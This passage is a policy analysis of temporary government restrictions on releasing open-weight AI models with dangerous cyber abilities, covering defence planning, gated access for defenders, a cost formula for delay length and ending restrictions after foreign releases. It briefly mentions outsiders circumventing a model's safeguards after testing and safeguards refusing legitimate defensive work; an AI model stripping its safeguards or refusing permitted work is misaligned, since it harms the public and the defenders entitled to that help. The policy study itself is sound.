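A rule will miss dangerous models if its definition is too narrow or its test uses the wrong settings, as in Japan's first run of GLM-5.3. The sign of either problem is that a model passes, and within weeks of its release outsiders get it to do what the rule was supposed to prevent. The sign of a definition that is too broad is a growing list of blocked models that are no better at the dangerous task than foreign weights already online.

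One official should be responsible for a defence plan and have a budget for it that is available on the first day of the restriction. Bernardi and colleagues point out that societies adapt partly on their own but usually do better with deliberate planning. For attacks on infrastructure, they suggest measures including backup systems and plans for rapid repair, which need funding. Landolt and colleagues found that the defender's speed at writing and testing patches had the most influence on the outcome, so paying maintainers and testers is a sensible place to start.

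Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse the White House announced on July 14, 2026, could take responsibility for the software part. It is run with private companies, and it checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the government and operators of critical infrastructure. Commey notes that the White House said in its announcement that work had begun but gave no figures for how quickly anyone fixed the flaws.

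A plan can most easily fail by producing reports of flaws without getting them fixed, as happened with much of the open-source work under Project Glasswing. Officials should therefore count tested patches, systems that have installed them, and organisations that received help. If the number of reported flaws climbs every month but the number of installed fixes doesn't, *a* is close to zero and the delay is achieving very little.

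Security teams, hospitals' software suppliers and vaccine researchers should have gated access to the restricted model, or to a closed one at least as good, during the delay. Too few of them may qualify, or safeguards may block their work, as they did when Hugging Face investigated its break-in. For emergencies, Commey suggests that critical organisations could keep an approved model on their own machines, or that a developer could offer identified responders a special mode with separate workspaces and logs that nobody can secretly alter.

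The government can detect this failure by recording how long applicants wait, how many small organisations get access, and how often the model refuses legitimate work. Access can also be too loose. If accounts turn up for sale or the weights leak, attackers have the ability, and the government should end the restriction even if doing so is embarrassing.

**An end date.** Another month of delay is worth its cost as long as

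a × h × e^(−aD/T) > c

If h is $500 million, c is $200 million and T is 6, a delay of 5.5 months is justified when defenders work at full pace, but only 2.7 months at half pace. In this example, officials whose plan is behind schedule should therefore get a shorter restriction unless they can speed up the work, even though they will naturally ask for an extension. If the harm is very large, slower work justifies a longer delay. With h at $2 billion, the justified delay is 19 months at half pace, compared with 14 at full pace, though a foreign model would almost certainly arrive first.

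*Beyond the Binary* is stricter and would have developers open a model only when there is credible evidence that they can reduce its risks. This puts the burden of proof on the developer and sets no end date for the restriction. That makes sense if other countries apply the same standard. If they don't, a developer that can't provide the evidence stays blocked while an equally capable foreign model circulates, so the government should have to justify each extension of the restriction.

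An end date fails when renewal becomes routine, as when a second or third extension is based on the same danger as the first, with no new test results and no account of what defenders did in the meantime. The date can also be too early, so Commey's proposal to tie it to milestones is sensible, as long as a missed milestone triggers a review and not an automatic extension. Commey also proposes a review after new foreign weights are released, the cost of running models falls sharply, or evidence emerges that users have removed the safeguards.

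A restriction could be removed once an equally capable foreign model is openly released. The 2025 export rule on closed weights worked in a similar way. According to the National Law Review, it didn't control any model trained with fewer computing operations than the most advanced model with published weights, so the threshold rose automatically. Such a threshold is quick to apply, but computing power is a poor guide to a particular ability, as GLM-5.3 showed when its exploit writing improved sharply on an unchanged base model. A restriction on a named ability would instead need a test of that ability, which an agency could run on each leading foreign model as soon as its weights are published.

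The most likely failure is that the agency takes too long to end the restriction after a foreign release. At $200 million a month, each extra week costs about $46 million and gains nothing. The delay can be measured as the number of days between the foreign release and the end of the restriction. To limit it, the restriction could lapse by default if the agency misses a deadline of, say, two weeks. Under the export rules on foreign availability in the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), when the government lifts controls on one item, it also lifts them on similar items that are no more capable. With a similar rule for model weights, weaker domestic models wouldn't each need their own decision. But the export rules also let the president keep a control despite foreign availability, and nobody can appeal that decision. Copying that power would let a temporary restriction become permanent.

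The agency could also lift the restriction too soon. A foreign developer's own benchmark scores may exaggerate what its model can do, and an open model may be hard to run. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, according to Commey, while Meta's Muse Spark Open runs on two desktop computers. If a small domestic model had the same dangerous ability as a very large foreign one, publishing it would still give that ability to many more people. The agency should therefore compare what the two models cost to run as well as what they can do. If it misjudges either, attacks will jump after the domestic release even though the foreign weights have been available for weeks.
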